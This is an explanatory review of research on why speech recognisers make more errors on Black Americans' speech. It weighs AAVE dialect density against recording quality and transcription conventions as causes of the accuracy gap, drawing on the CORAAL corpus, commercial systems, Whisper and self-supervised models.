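# African American Vernacular English and speech recognition errors: does dialect density explain the accuracy gap?

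## Dialect density, word error rate and the gap to be explained

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, which turns recorded speech into text, makes more mistakes on the speech of many Black Americans than on that of white Americans. Researchers largely agree that the gap exists but disagree about its cause. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) reports that five commercial systems had an average word error rate of 0.35 on interviews with Black speakers and 0.19 on interviews with white speakers. Larger systems have not clearly closed the gap since then. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites an evaluation of 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 in which the gap between mainstream US English and minority accents did not reliably shrink.

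One influential explanation for the accuracy gap is that many Black Americans speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and errors rise with dialect density, the number of AAVE features per word. Rival explanations involve the recordings, the rules for counting errors, vocabulary and grammar, or a few features that cause most of the extra errors. Why some Black speakers are harder to transcribe than others is a separate question from why Black speakers as a group are harder to transcribe than white speakers. Dialect density could predict which Black speakers are harder to transcribe quite well and still leave part of the gap unexplained, if Black speakers with hardly any AAVE features also got worse transcripts than white speakers.

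Transcription errors can harm speakers when employers evaluate job interviews by machine or criminal justice agencies transcribe court proceedings automatically, two uses that Koenecke and colleagues mention. The remedy for the accuracy gap also depends on its cause, since more AAVE training data will do little if the problem is the microphone.

In *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) asked 30 African American users to keep a two-week diary of their use of voice technology. Twenty-eight said they had changed how they spoke to get better results, and 23 reported frustration when errors occurred. Five blamed themselves for the errors, for instance for speaking too fast. The researchers recruited only people who already believed that the way they spoke caused the errors, so these figures do not measure how common the experience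 is among Black users in general. But the changes in speech that participants reported show that people may talk to a device differently from how they talk to an interviewer, and much of the evidence on dialect density comes from interviews.

### African American Vernacular English

AAVE is a variety of English with its own regular rules of pronunciation and grammar. Many Black Americans speak it, to differing degrees, and many do not. Linguists also call it African American English or African American Language. They usually describe it by contrast with Mainstream American English, the varieties that schools, broadcasters and most speech datasets treat as standard.

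| Feature | AAVE example | Mainstream American English |
|---|---|---|
| Consonant cluster reduction (last consonant of a final pair dropped) | "tes" | "test" |
| "Th" as a d-like sound | "dat" | "that" |
| Missing "r" after a vowel | "fo" | "four" |
| Null copula (no "is" or "are") | "he a pastor" | "he's a pastor" |
| Habitual "be" | "she be working" | "she is usually working" |
| Completive "done" | "it done changed" | "it has already changed" |
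| Negative concord | "he ain't seen nothing" | "he hasn't seen anything" |

These patterns depend on context. According to Mojarad and Tang's summary, AAVE speakers can drop the verb "be" only in the present tense, and only where Mainstream American English allows a contraction. "He's a pastor" can therefore become "he a pastor", but the "is" stays in "I know who he is" because it can't be contracted there. Cluster reduction is more a matter of likelihood. Speakers do it more often before a consonant than before a vowel, and more often in a word like "wind" than in "guessed", where the final sound marks the past tense.

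Few of these features are unique to AAVE. Southern white working-class and Appalachian speakers also reduce final consonant clusters, though at different rates. *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a guide from the Online Resources for African American Language (ORAAL) project at the University of Oregon, notes that AAVE shares many features with other American varieties. An annotator checking recordings of white speakers for AAVE features would therefore find some.

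### How a recogniser works

Older recognisers consist of separate parts. The software cuts the audio into very short slices, and an acoustic model assigns each slice a probability for each speech sound. A pronunciation dictionary links strings of sounds to words. A language model, which engineers train on text, gives the probability of each word in view of the words around it; Koenecke and colleagues offer the example of a model that puts a 5% chance on "fence" after "the dog jumped over the". The recogniser then searches for the word sequence with the highest combined score, in essence

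P(audio | words) × P(words),

where the acoustic model and dictionary supply the left-hand term and the language model supplies the right-hand one.

AAVE can lead to errors through either the acoustic model or the language model. If a speaker says "tes" and the dictionary lists only the full pronunciation of "test", the sounds fit the name "Tess" better. The language model may still correct this, because "I passed the test" is a much more likely sentence than "I passed the Tess". With "he a pastor", the language model can wrongly favor "he's a pastor" even when the acoustic model has matched every sound correctly.

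Newer systems learn acoustic and language modelling together. Whisper, which OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio paired with text, is a single neural network that generates each piece of its transcript from the audio and the text it has already produced. Other designs fall in between. For example, wav2vec 2.0 first learns patterns from unlabelled audio, then learns to output letters, and is often used without a language model. Researchers can't test the acoustic model separately in a single network, so they have to infer the source of an error from which words the system gets wrong.

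### Word error rate

To score a recogniser, researchers compare its output with a human transcript, the reference transcript. They line the two up and count the words that the system got wrong (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) or added (insertions, I). Word error rate (WER) is the sum of these divided by N, the number of words in the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

In an invented example, a speaker says "and she left her test on the desk last night" and the system produces "she left her text on the desk last night too". The system has deleted "and", substituted "text" for "test" and inserted "too", which makes three errors in ten words, or a WER of 0.3. The deletion counts as much as the substitution, though only the latter changes the meaning. Insertions add errors without increasing N, the number of words spoken, so WER can exceed 1.

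Word error rate depends on the transcriber as well as the system. If the reference reads "he a pastor" and the system writes "he is a pastor", the output has one error in three words. If the transcriber had added the "is" to the reference, the same output would have no errors.

### Dialect density

Dialect density puts a number on how much AAVE a stretch of speech contains. An annotator listens for AAVE features, counts them, and divides by the number of words. Johnson, Everson and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Dialect Density Estimation for African American English*, write the measure as

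density = (N_ph + N_ms) / N,

where N_ph is the number of sound features, N_ms the number of grammar features and N the number of words.

Koenecke and colleagues count five dialect features in a 13-word sentence from a speaker in Princeville, North Carolina: "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name." The three pronunciation features are a dropped final consonant in "at", a d-like sound at the start of "that", and a vowel in place of the first "r" in "Enterprise". The two grammatical features are the missing plural "-s" on "name" and the use of "done" to mark the change as complete. The sentence's dialect density is therefore 5/13, or 0.38.

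Most speech scores much lower. The 150 snippets that a linguist annotated for that study had an average density of 0.11. They averaged 47 words, with 3.5 sound features and only 0.5 grammar features, so density as ASR researchers measure it is largely a count of pronunciations. Speakers with similar densities can also speak quite differently. Johnson and colleagues give average densities of 0.047 for speakers from Rochester, New York, and 0.042 for speakers from the Lower East Side of Manhattan. Sound features make up nearly all of the Rochester figure (0.041), while grammar features make up more than half of the Lower East Side figure (0.025). Different teams annotated the two sites, which may account for some of the contrast, but one mixture could easily be harder to recognise than the other.

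Dialect density measures come from research on children's language. *Language Variation in the Writing of African American Students* (Fitton, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) describes several, including the share of utterances with at least one dialect feature and the number of features per word. Researchers used such measures to test whether dialect use was associated with reading achievement and to follow children as they grew up. One project, described by NC State, recruited children from North Carolina day-care programmes from 1990 and measured their dialect density from the age of three. *The Growth of Complex Syntax in School-Age African American Children* uses a 15-item test and calculates AAVE answers as a percentage of all answers that were clearly either AAVE or mainstream. Unlike features per word, this percentage measures how often children use AAVE when they have the opportunity.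 A speaker who reduces every final consonant cluster but uses few words that end in one scores high on the share of opportunities taken and low on features per word.

Most of the earlier child-language work that used density measures counted grammatical features. Koenecke and colleagues added pronunciation features and weighted every feature equally. They acknowledge an objection that linguists had already raised, that such a measure does not capture a speaker's whole linguistic system. It counts each departure from Mainstream American English separately and leaves out how the features work together. "She working" describes what she is doing now and "she be working" describes what she usually does, but each adds one to the count. The count also mostly misses pitch, rhythm and vowel length, which a recogniser has to handle in every word. A speaker with a density near zero may therefore still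 sound quite unlike the voices in a system's training data.

Annotators also have to agree on what they hear. Koenecke and colleagues had two more linguists each recode ten snippets, and the resulting densities correlated with the main annotator's at 0.92 and 0.74. Agreement is harder to reach on single words. Two annotators working with Mojarad and Tang judged whether speakers had dropped the last consonant in 2,714 words ending in consonant clusters. They agreed only 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Annotators who differ over particular words can still produce totals that put snippets in much the same order, so density is safer as a ranking than as an exact quantity.

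### The recordings behind the numbers

Much of this research uses the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL). In *The Corpus of Regional African American Language*, Kendall and Farrington (2023) call it the first public corpus of its kind. Its interviews, with over 220 speakers born between 1888 and 2005, are divided into eight sets. The table combines ORAAL's published details about each set with recording dates from Mojarad and Tang.

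| Community | Years | Main speakers | Source of the speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit, Michigan | 1966 | 40 | The Detroit Dialect Study |
| Washington, DC | 1968–1969 | 68 | Ralph Fasold's study of the city |
| Princeville, North Carolina | 2003–2004 | 16 | North Carolina Language and Life Project |
| Lower East Side, New York | 2008–2009 | 10 | Kara Becker's doctoral research |
| Washington, DC | 2015–2017 | 48 | Friends of friends, across age, gender and class |
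| Rochester, New York | 2016–2017 | 14 | Sharese King's doctoral research |
| Atlanta, Georgia | 2017–2018 | 13 | One circle of friends, many from elsewhere |
| Valdosta, Georgia | 2017–2019 | 12 | Mostly people close to the interviewer |

None of these sets is a random sample of a town. The Atlanta speakers know one another, and many grew up elsewhere. Most of the Valdosta speakers already had a close relationship with the interviewer, so they may well have spoken in a more relaxed way than they would have with a stranger. An average for "Valdosta" or "Atlanta" therefore describes only the people recorded, as they spoke in those interviews. Koenecke and colleagues took their Black speakers from Princeville, Rochester and the newer Washington set, and their white speakers from a separate collection of interviews in California.

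Under the *CORAAL User Guide* (Kendall and Farrington, 2018), transcribers keep the grammar as spoken, so "was" stays where Mainstream American English has "were", and "father mother house" gets no possessive "-s". They use standard spelling for most pronunciations, so "runnin" becomes "running". They also use it when a form could reflect either pronunciation or grammar. A speaker who drops the "d" in "the boy named Bill" may be reducing a consonant cluster or leaving the verb unmarked, but the transcriber writes "named" either way. Exceptions to standard spelling include "aks" for "ask", "finna" for "fixing to" and "tryna" for "trying to".

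Anyone who uses the corpus to test a recogniser can therefore get a rough count of grammar features from the transcripts alone, but counting sound features requires a person or software to go back to the audio. A recogniser's score will get worse if it changes AAVE grammar to mainstream grammar, but will mostly improve if it writes AAVE pronunciations in mainstream spelling.

### What would explain the gap

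Average dialect density differs between communities, but density also varies between speakers within a community and from one moment to the next in a single speaker. Fitton and colleagues describe earlier work in which African American students used AAVE features at different rates when telling stories about their past and when chatting with a white clinician. One of the diary keepers in the study by Mengesha and colleagues, a young woman from Garland, Texas, had noticed that voice technology gave her different results when she did not speak in her dialect.

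Error rates can rise with dialect density across communities even if density makes no difference within any of them. In a hypothetical example, three speakers in one town have densities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, and the recogniser's error rate is 0.20 for each. In a second town, the densities are 0.17, 0.20 and 0.23, and the error rate is 0.40 for each. A line fitted through all six points slopes steeply upward, but a speaker in the second town who gave up every AAVE feature would still get an error rate of 0.40, because something else about the town is responsible, perhaps the room or the interviewer's equipment. Koenecke and colleagues fitted a single line through 50 snippets from each of three communities, so their line mixes differences between communities with differences within them.

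A confounder is a factor that affects error rates and also differs between the groups being compared, so its effect can be mistaken for an effect of the groups themselves. Recording equipment is one candidate, since fieldworkers recorded Princeville on cassette and Rochester digitally. Confounders also matter in research on dialect density and reading. Earlier studies had linked heavier use of AAVE features to weaker reading, but Fitton and colleagues found, in the writing of 207 African American students, that density no longer significantly predicted reading scores once they controlled for family income, sample length and errors that are errors in any dialect. Students from poorer homes had used more AAVE features, and income can affect reading in ways other than through dialect.

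For density to explain the gap between Black and white speakers, then, it has to do more than rise and fall with errors among Black speakers. The link has to survive when recording, region and the speaker's other traits stay the same. The groups also have to differ in density by enough to produce a gap of the size that researchers observe. In the simplest form,

gap in WER = (extra errors per AAVE feature) × (difference in average density) + remainder,

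and the smaller the remainder, the more density explains. Rough figures from Koenecke and colleagues give a sense of scale. The gap is 0.16, and average density among the annotated Black speakers is 0.11. If white speakers scored zero, each AAVE feature would have to come with about one and a half extra errors (0.16/0.11) for the remainder to vanish. White speakers almost certainly do not score zero, given how many of them reduce final clusters, and every feature an annotator found in their speech would raise the number of errors that each AAVE feature has to account for.

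## The view that errors rise with dialect density

Koenecke and colleagues designed their comparison so that age, gender and recording length could not explain the result. They used interviews with Black adults from three CORAAL communities and with white adults from Sacramento and Humboldt County, a mostly white rural area of northern California. They chose interviews with generally good sound and extracted the longest stretches, between 5 and 50 seconds, in which only the interviewee spoke. Dropping stretches with fewer than five words left 4,445 snippets from 73 Black speakers and 4,372 from 51 white speakers.

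The researchers then used propensity-score matching. A statistical model estimated the probability that a snippet came from a Black speaker, given the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. They paired each snippet with one from the other group that had an almost identical probability (using a tolerance, or caliper, of 0.001) and dropped snippets without a match. Paired snippets can still differ, but the two groups have similar mixes of ages, genders and lengths overall. Each group kept 2,141 snippets, for a total of 19.8 hours of audio from 73 Black and 42 white speakers.

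The matching did not cover region, recording equipment or speed of speech. However, the two groups' average speeds were similar, since the Black speakers said 104,486 words and the white speakers 98,653 in about the same total time.

The five systems, from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, each had an error rate nearly twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. The average WER was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's system made the fewest errors, with WERs of 0.27 and 0.15, and Apple's made the most, with 0.45 and 0.23. After averaging the five systems' error rates for each snippet, the researchers found that 23% of Black speakers' snippets had a WER above 0.5, compared with 1.6% of white speakers' snippets. The researchers suggest treating transcripts with that many errors as unusable.

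### Errors and density by community

The evidence that dialect explains the accuracy gap comes from differences between places, not from the group figures. Koenecke and colleagues compared dialect density with errors in 50 randomly chosen snippets from each of the three Black communities, which a linguist had coded for AAVE features.

| Community | Speakers | Median WER | Mean dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|
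| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 | 0.31 | 0.088 |
| Rochester, New York | 13 | 0.20 | 0.047 |
| Sacramento, California | 17 | 0.18 | not measured |
| Humboldt County, California | 25 | 0.15 | not measured |

The Black communities rank in the same order by recognition errors as by dialect density, and the difference in density between each pair is statistically significant. Speakers in Princeville used about one AAVE feature in every five words, and speakers in Rochester about one in every 21.

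Rochester is the best evidence for the density view, because it bears on the gap between Black and white speakers as well as on differences among Black speakers. Its speakers are Black and come from the same corpus as the other Black speakers, with the same transcription conventions, yet the systems made about as many errors on their speech as on white Californians' speech. If recognisers did badly on Black speakers whatever their dialect, Rochester's error rate should have been close to Washington's. Recording equipment can't easily explain the difference between the two places, because fieldworkers recorded both digitally in 2016.

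However, the Rochester result is based on 13 people. Koenecke and colleagues say they can't tell whether the pattern reflects real differences between places or quirks of the speakers in their sample.

The white speakers in Koenecke and colleagues' study all came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States, so some of the gap could be regional. The researchers give two reasons to doubt this: errors rise with dialect density, and Sacramento and Humboldt had similar error rates although one is the state capital and the other is rural. Neither reason rules out a regional effect, because the first concerns only Black speakers and the second only Californians. A white speaker from eastern North Carolina might also have got a poor transcript. The researchers call for comparisons of Black and white speakers from the same region.

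### Men and women

Dialect density also differs between men and women in the direction the view predicts. Among the coded snippets, men's speech had a density of 0.13 and women's 0.096. The average WER was 0.41 for Black men and 0.30 for Black women, while the gap between white men (0.21) and white women (0.17) was smaller.

The size of the difference between Black men and Black women fits this view less well. Men had 0.11 more errors per word but only 0.034 more AAVE features per word, so density could explain the whole difference only if each extra feature came with more than three extra errors. The density difference is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.02, calculated from the standard errors that Koenecke and colleagues give for each group. Men may be harder to transcribe for other reasons too. Koenecke and colleagues cite earlier work in which recognisers did worse on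 men's conversational speech, probably because men used shorter, more reduced pronunciations and hesitated or restarted more. Only some of those reduced pronunciations would count as AAVE features.

### Newer models on the same snippets

Outsiders could not inspect the commercial systems of 2020, and their makers have since replaced them. Chang, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, tested whether the pattern held for a different kind of recogniser. They used four self-supervised models (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and XLS-R), which learn first from audio without transcripts. On top of each, they trained a smaller network to produce text, using 100 hours of audiobook recordings. A fifth recogniser, the baseline, had the same small network but worked from measurements of the energy in each frequency band,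 with no earlier training. None of the five had a separate language model.

The team drew its Black speakers from the same three CORAAL communities and its white speakers from the Nationwide Speech Project, a set of recordings of people aged 18 to 25, ten from each of six US dialect regions. Propensity-score matching on age, gender and clip length left 922 utterances in each group. The team also ran the models on the 150 snippets that Koenecke and colleagues had coded, and compared each snippet's dialect density with its error rate. The slope in the table is the increase in WER associated with one more AAVE feature per word.

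| Model | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Gap | Correlation of density and WER | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.528 | 0.372 | 0.156 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| HuBERT | 0.437 | 0.298 | 0.139 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| WavLM | 0.281 | 0.213 | 0.068 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| XLS-R | 0.527 | 0.390 | 0.137 | 0.59 | 1.08 |
| Baseline | 0.748 | 0.653 | 0.095 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

Every model made more errors on Black speakers' speech and on snippets with more AAVE features. A slope near 1 is what one would expect if a typical feature caused an error only in the word where it occurs. WavLM made roughly half as many errors as wav2vec 2.0 on Black speakers' utterances, but its slope was almost the same, so a more accurate model did not necessarily make fewer additional errors per feature.

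The correlations for the four self-supervised models, 0.44 to 0.61, are lower than the 0.74 that Chang and colleagues give for the 2020 systems. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, so density accounts for 19% to 38% of the variation in errors between snippets for the newer models and 55% for the older ones. The two sets of figures are not quite comparable, because Koenecke and colleagues plotted density against the average error rate of five systems. Averaging reduces the effect of mistakes peculiar to any one system, which tends to raise a correlation.

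The models' mistakes also resemble the features that the linguist counted. Chang and colleagues found that the four self-supervised models together transcribed "and" as "an" 207 times and "that" as "dat" 69 times. The models added "-s" to the end of a word 1,268 times in Black speakers' utterances and 711 times in white speakers', which suggests that they were often supplying an ending that AAVE speakers had left out.

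The regional error rates are harder to reconcile with the density view. Rochester had the lowest error rate of any Black community, at 0.401, but this was still higher than the rate for white speakers in any region, which peaked at 0.345 in the Mid-Atlantic. In the 2020 study, Rochester's speakers did about as well as white Californians. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that recording quality and transcription practice may have contributed to the gap. The white speakers were recorded in a sound-attenuated booth, and software that rates sound quality from 1 to 5 gave their matched recordings an average of 3.00, against 2.29 for the Black speakers' recordings.

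The density result is also not independent of the earlier one. It comes from new models but uses the same 150 snippets and the same linguist's coding, so any peculiarity of those snippets, such as poor sound in the high-density ones, would affect both results. Mojarad and Tang cite these two studies when they write that utterances with more AAVE features have higher error rates.

### How much of the gap density could cover

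Multiplying each model's slope by the mean density of the coded snippets, 0.11, and comparing the product with the model's gap gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap could be due to density. Neither research team made this calculation. The last column repeats it assuming that white speakers have a density of 0.03, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Model | 0.11 × slope | Gap | Share of gap | Share if white speakers' density is 0.03 |
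|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.111 | 0.156 | 71% | 52% |
| HuBERT | 0.086 | 0.139 | 62% | 45% |
| WavLM | 0.104 | 0.068 | 153% | 112% |
| XLS-R | 0.119 | 0.137 | 87% | 63% |
| Baseline | 0.080 | 0.095 | 85% | 62% |

If white speakers used no AAVE features, dialect density could account for between three-fifths and nearly nine-tenths of the gap for four of the five models. This is the best quantitative support for the view that density explains the gap between groups. The estimates are close to an upper limit, however, because nobody coded the white speakers' recordings and their true density is almost certainly above zero.

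The 153% figure for WavLM casts doubt on the method. Density can't account for more than the whole gap unless something else made the white speakers harder to transcribe, and the booth recordings make that unlikely. A simpler explanation is that the slopes and the gaps come from different samples. The slopes come from the 150 coded snippets, 108 of which were not in the matched sample used to measure the gaps. The white speakers were all 25 or younger, so the matching favored young Black speakers, whose average density may not have been 0.11.

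The slopes may also be too steep or too shallow. If snippets with more AAVE features also tended to have worse audio quality, the slope would include the effect of audio quality. If the linguist's counts contained random mistakes, the slope would be too shallow.

### Three communities, three slopes

The 2020 community figures allow a similar check, which the researchers also did not make. If each AAVE feature adds the same number of errors everywhere, the slope of error rate against dialect density should be the same between any two communities.

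| Pair | Difference in median WER | Difference in mean density | Slope | Implied WER at zero density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rochester and Princeville | 0.18 | 0.143 | 1.3 | 0.14 |
| Rochester and Washington | 0.11 | 0.041 | 2.7 | 0.07 |
| Washington and Princeville | 0.07 | 0.102 | 0.7 | 0.25 |

Each additional dialect feature comes with nearly three additional errors between Rochester and Washington, but fewer than one between Washington and Princeville, a fourfold difference in slope. The first figure is hard to believe if a feature mostly causes errors in the word that contains it.

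The last column gives the error rate that each line predicts for a speaker with no AAVE features. The lines have different implications for the gap between Black and white speakers, and three communities are too few to tell which line is right. The line through Rochester and Princeville predicts 0.14, close to the 0.15 and 0.18 for white speakers at the two California sites, so density would explain the whole gap. The line through Washington and Princeville predicts 0.25, which would leave a sizeable gap even for Black speakers who used no AAVE features. The line through Rochester and Washington predicts 0.07, which would mean that such speakers got much more accurate transcripts than white Californians.

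Washington's median WER is about 0.06 higher than the line between the other two communities predicts. To fall on that line, its speakers would need a dialect density of about 0.13 instead of 0.088. Errors may rise steeply with the first few features and then level off, or Washington speakers may use more of the features that cause errors. Something unrelated to dialect, such as the interviewers' equipment or the speakers' pace, could also have raised the errors there.

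The comparison is rough because it sets median error rates from all the matched snippets against mean dialect densities from only 50 snippets per community. A few unusual speakers could have moved any of the three averages.

### Estimating density automatically

Many of these problems exist because coding dialect density by hand is slow, so researchers have very little density data. Software that could estimate density from a recording would let them measure thousands of snippets, including those of white speakers.

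In 2022 Johnson and colleagues built a system to estimate dialect density in CORAAL speech. It combined a numerical summary of the speaker's voice, measures of pitch and rhythm, and information from a recogniser's transcript. The team judged the system by how closely its estimates correlated with hand-coded densities.

Johnson, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *An exploratory study on dialect density estimation*, treated density estimation as a classification task, sorting utterances into five levels from none to 0.2 or more. They used 208 hand-coded utterances, about two hours of speech, from 65 adults in five CORAAL communities. Most of the data came from the 150 snippets in the 2020 study, and the team coded the rest, from the Lower East Side and Valdosta. When the researchers held out a random fifth of the data for testing, the classifier chose the right level for 60.1% of utterances,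 compared with 26.0% for always guessing the most common level. When they trained it on four communities and tested it on the fifth, accuracy fell to 46.3%, compared with 15.5% for guessing. On recordings of 203 children from the Atlanta area, it reached 73.8%, compared with 39.4% for guessing.

The drop for an unseen community matters because a tool for explaining errors has to work on speakers and recordings unlike those it learned from. Differences in sound quality may cause part of the drop. Johnson and colleagues found that software can easily tell some CORAAL communities apart by the sound quality of their recordings. An estimator could learn to recognise Princeville's recordings and assign them a high density without detecting any AAVE feature. The 2022 system was especially prone to this because one of its inputs was a guess at the speaker's community, which the team removed in 2024.

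Using such estimates to explain recognition errors raises a further difficulty, because both systems take some of their evidence from a recogniser's transcript. In the 2024 version, a language model scores how unlikely each transcript is, and the researchers expected errors caused by dialect to raise that score. This is sensible for predicting density, but if the estimate depends partly on recognition errors, some correlation between density and errors is built in. An estimator that relied only on the sound would avoid this.

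The hand coding behind the 2024 system extends the comparison between communities from three to five. In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) measured Whisper's error rate on each community's interviews, including the interviewers' speech. One of their lists puts the communities in the wrong order, so the figures below follow their discussion of the results.

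| Community | Mean dialect density | Whisper WER |
|---|---|---|
| Lower East Side, New York | 0.042 | 0.27 |
| Rochester, New York | 0.047 | 0.14 |
| Washington, DC (2015–2017) | 0.088 | 0.20 |
| Valdosta, Georgia | 0.141 | 0.19 |
| Princeville, North Carolina | 0.194 | 0.33 |

Rochester and Princeville again have the most extreme error rates, but the rates in the other three communities do not follow density. The Lower East Side has the lowest density and the second-highest error rate, and its interviewees did not have their own microphones. Valdosta has a much higher density than Washington but about the same error rate. Density predicts errors poorly across these five places unless one allows for how fieldworkers made the recordings.

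### Within one community, and within one speaker

Comparing speakers from the same community would remove many of these differences, because those speakers share a region and usually the same fieldworker and equipment. Koenecke and colleagues published the density scores for their 150 snippets, so anyone can fit a separate line for each community. Chang and colleagues reused the scores but give only one correlation per model for all 150. The samples would be small, because the coded snippets come from 11 speakers in Rochester, 22 in Washington and 10 in Princeville, according to Johnson and colleagues. Several snippets from one person are also not independent evidence.

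Chang and colleagues' figures suggest that density may matter within communities. Their models' error rate was 0.062 higher in Princeville than in Rochester, a slope of about 0.4 against dialect density. Across individual snippets, the slope was about 1. That slope is a weighted average of the slopes between and within communities, so the slope within communities would have to be steeper than 1. This evidence is weak because the error rates by community come from the matched sample, while the densities come from the 150 snippets.

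*Biases and Speech-to-Text Efficacy for British English Varieties*, by Hung, Cardoso and colleagues, comes closer to a direct test, although it does not involve AAVE. The researchers ran Google's speech-to-text service on high-quality recordings of ten men, two from each of five varieties, performing the same scripted answers. They measured density as the share of opportunities in which a speaker used an accent feature. In two varieties of southern England, the speaker with more accent features had the higher word error rate, at 0.31 versus 0.15 for Multicultural London English and 0.22 versus 0.12 for Estuary English.

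The relation did not hold across varieties. The two speakers from West Yorkshire had some of the highest densities and the lowest error rates, 0.09 and 0.10. They also spoke the most slowly, and Hung and colleagues found that speed of speech had a stronger effect than anything else they measured. Comparing speakers within the two southern pairs does not completely isolate the effect of density either, because in each pair the speaker with more accent features also spoke slightly faster.

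The cleanest test would record one person speaking with more and then fewer AAVE features, keeping voice, region and microphone the same. The diary keepers who altered their speech for voice technology reported this kind of shift, but people who shift towards Mainstream American English for a machine may also slow down and speak more clearly. A researcher would have to measure speed and clarity as well as density to know which had reduced the errors.

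## The view that recording and scoring create part of the gap

Fieldworkers recorded the CORAAL interviews over five decades on reel-to-reel tape, cassettes and digital devices, and linguists transcribed them by rules that recognisers do not follow. Some of the errors that accompany high dialect density may therefore come from the recording or the transcript rather than the speech. Noisy recordings and strict scoring rules widen the gap between Black and white speakers only if they add more errors for Black speakers.

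### How a poor recording causes errors

Most recognisers start from the energy in a set of frequency bands. Background noise adds energy to those bands and hides quiet sounds first. Vowels are usually loud enough to remain detectable, but the burst of a final "t" or "d" is short and weak, so "test" in a noisy recording can look much like "tes" in a clean one.

Distance from the microphone has a similar effect. The voice gets weaker while the room's echoes and hum stay at about the same level, and the echoes blur each sound into the next. Tape adds hiss, and cheap or worn equipment also loses high frequencies, which carry much of the difference between "s", "f" and "th". Researchers usually reduce audio to 16,000 samples a second before recognition, which discards everything above 8,000 hertz, so tape affects recognition only if it adds noise or loses frequencies below that limit.

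The same noise may also cause more errors on AAVE than on mainstream speech. When the sound is unclear, a recogniser relies more on which word sequences are likely, so it becomes more likely to turn "he a pastor" into "he's a pastor". Hiss could also raise the measured dialect density along with the errors, because an annotator who can't hear a final "t" may count it as a dropped consonant.

### Tape and digital recordings in CORAAL

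Princeville's recordings were cassettes from 2004, while fieldworkers recorded the other four sites digitally between 2014 and 2017. Koenecke and colleagues thought this difference was unlikely to affect their main results, and noted that dialect research often combines recordings from different years and equipment.

However, all the white speakers' interviews were digital, so the cassettes could only have lowered accuracy for Black speakers, and Princeville also had the highest dialect density in the study. Transcribers marked some speech as unintelligible in 16% of the CORAAL snippets and 11% of the Californian ones, so people may also have found the CORAAL audio harder to hear. The unintelligible passages did not produce the gap, since the researchers got nearly identical results after removing snippets with questionable content.

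Li and colleagues directly tested the effect of recording quality. They call the problem "confounding by provenance", meaning that both the dialect and the recording quality depend on where an interview came from. They ran Whisper large-v2 on seven CORAAL sets, all but Detroit. To measure how unusual each set's wording was, they also trained a small language model on the transcripts of one set at a time and calculated its letter-by-letter perplexity on the other sets. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Because the model uses only transcripts, tape noise cannot affect its perplexity directly.

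The last column of the table averages the perplexities from the six models trained on the other sets.

| Set | Recording | Whisper WER, whole interviews | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rochester | Digital | 0.14 | 7.5 |
| Valdosta | Digital | 0.19 | 9.1 |
| Washington, 2015–2017 | Digital | 0.20 | 8.2 |
| Atlanta | Digital | 0.21 | 8.5 |
| Washington, 1968–1969 | Reel-to-reel tape | 0.22 | 8.1 |
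| Lower East Side | Digital, no separate microphone for the interviewee | 0.27 | 7.0 |
| Princeville | Cassette | 0.33 | 10.7 |

The three sets with tape or without an interviewee microphone have the three highest error rates. The other four average 0.18.

The comparison between Rochester and the Lower East Side is the best evidence that recording matters. Both sets come from New York state, fieldworkers recorded both digitally, and the speakers have almost the same dialect density. The Lower East Side's wording is the easiest to predict of any set. Yet Whisper's error rate there was nearly twice Rochester's, and the missing microphone is the most obvious reason. Dialect could still contribute, because grammar features make up a larger share of the Lower East Side's dialect density.

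The samples are also small. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* that a study needs about 35 speakers per group to reliably detect a WER difference of 0.1, if individual speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of 0.15. For the difference of 0.13 between Rochester and the Lower East Side, their formula gives about 21 speakers per group, but the two sets have 14 and 10. More speech from the same people would help only a little, because it does not reduce the differences between speakers.

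The two Washington sets suggest that recording on tape adds few errors by itself. Whisper's error rate was 0.22 on the 1960s tapes and 0.20 on the recent digital interviews. But these figures include the interviewers' speech, and when Li and colleagues tested single utterances from interviewees, error rates on the 1960s recordings were considerably higher than on most other sets. Reel-to-reel tape is also usually less noisy than cassette tape because it is wider and moves faster. The small difference in Washington therefore does not show that Princeville's cassettes added few errors.

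Tape can't explain every difference in error rates, either. The commercial systems' median error rates for Washington and Rochester differed by 0.11, even though both sets of interviews are digital. Differences in microphones or rooms might account for some of that difference.

Differences between recording sources also confound newer research on individual AAVE features. Mojarad and Tang compared utterances with and without "is" or "are" by combining CORAAL sets from the 1960s to the 2010s, but they did not adjust for which set an utterance came from. They acknowledge that the recordings may have caused some of the extra errors they found where the verb was missing.

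### The Princeville documentary

To separate the effect of the place from that of the equipment, Li and colleagues used *This Side of The River*, a documentary about Princeville recorded with professional digital equipment. They prepared 316 utterances by Black residents in the same way as the CORAAL speech. Whisper's WER was 0.29 on the film, compared with 0.56 on single utterances from the Princeville interviews.

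Whisper did almost as well on the film as on the two Georgia sets, where its error rate on single utterances was between 0.25 and 0.27. Li and colleagues argue that the film's interviews closely resemble CORAAL's, with equipment the only major difference. If so, poor recording roughly doubled Whisper's errors on Princeville.

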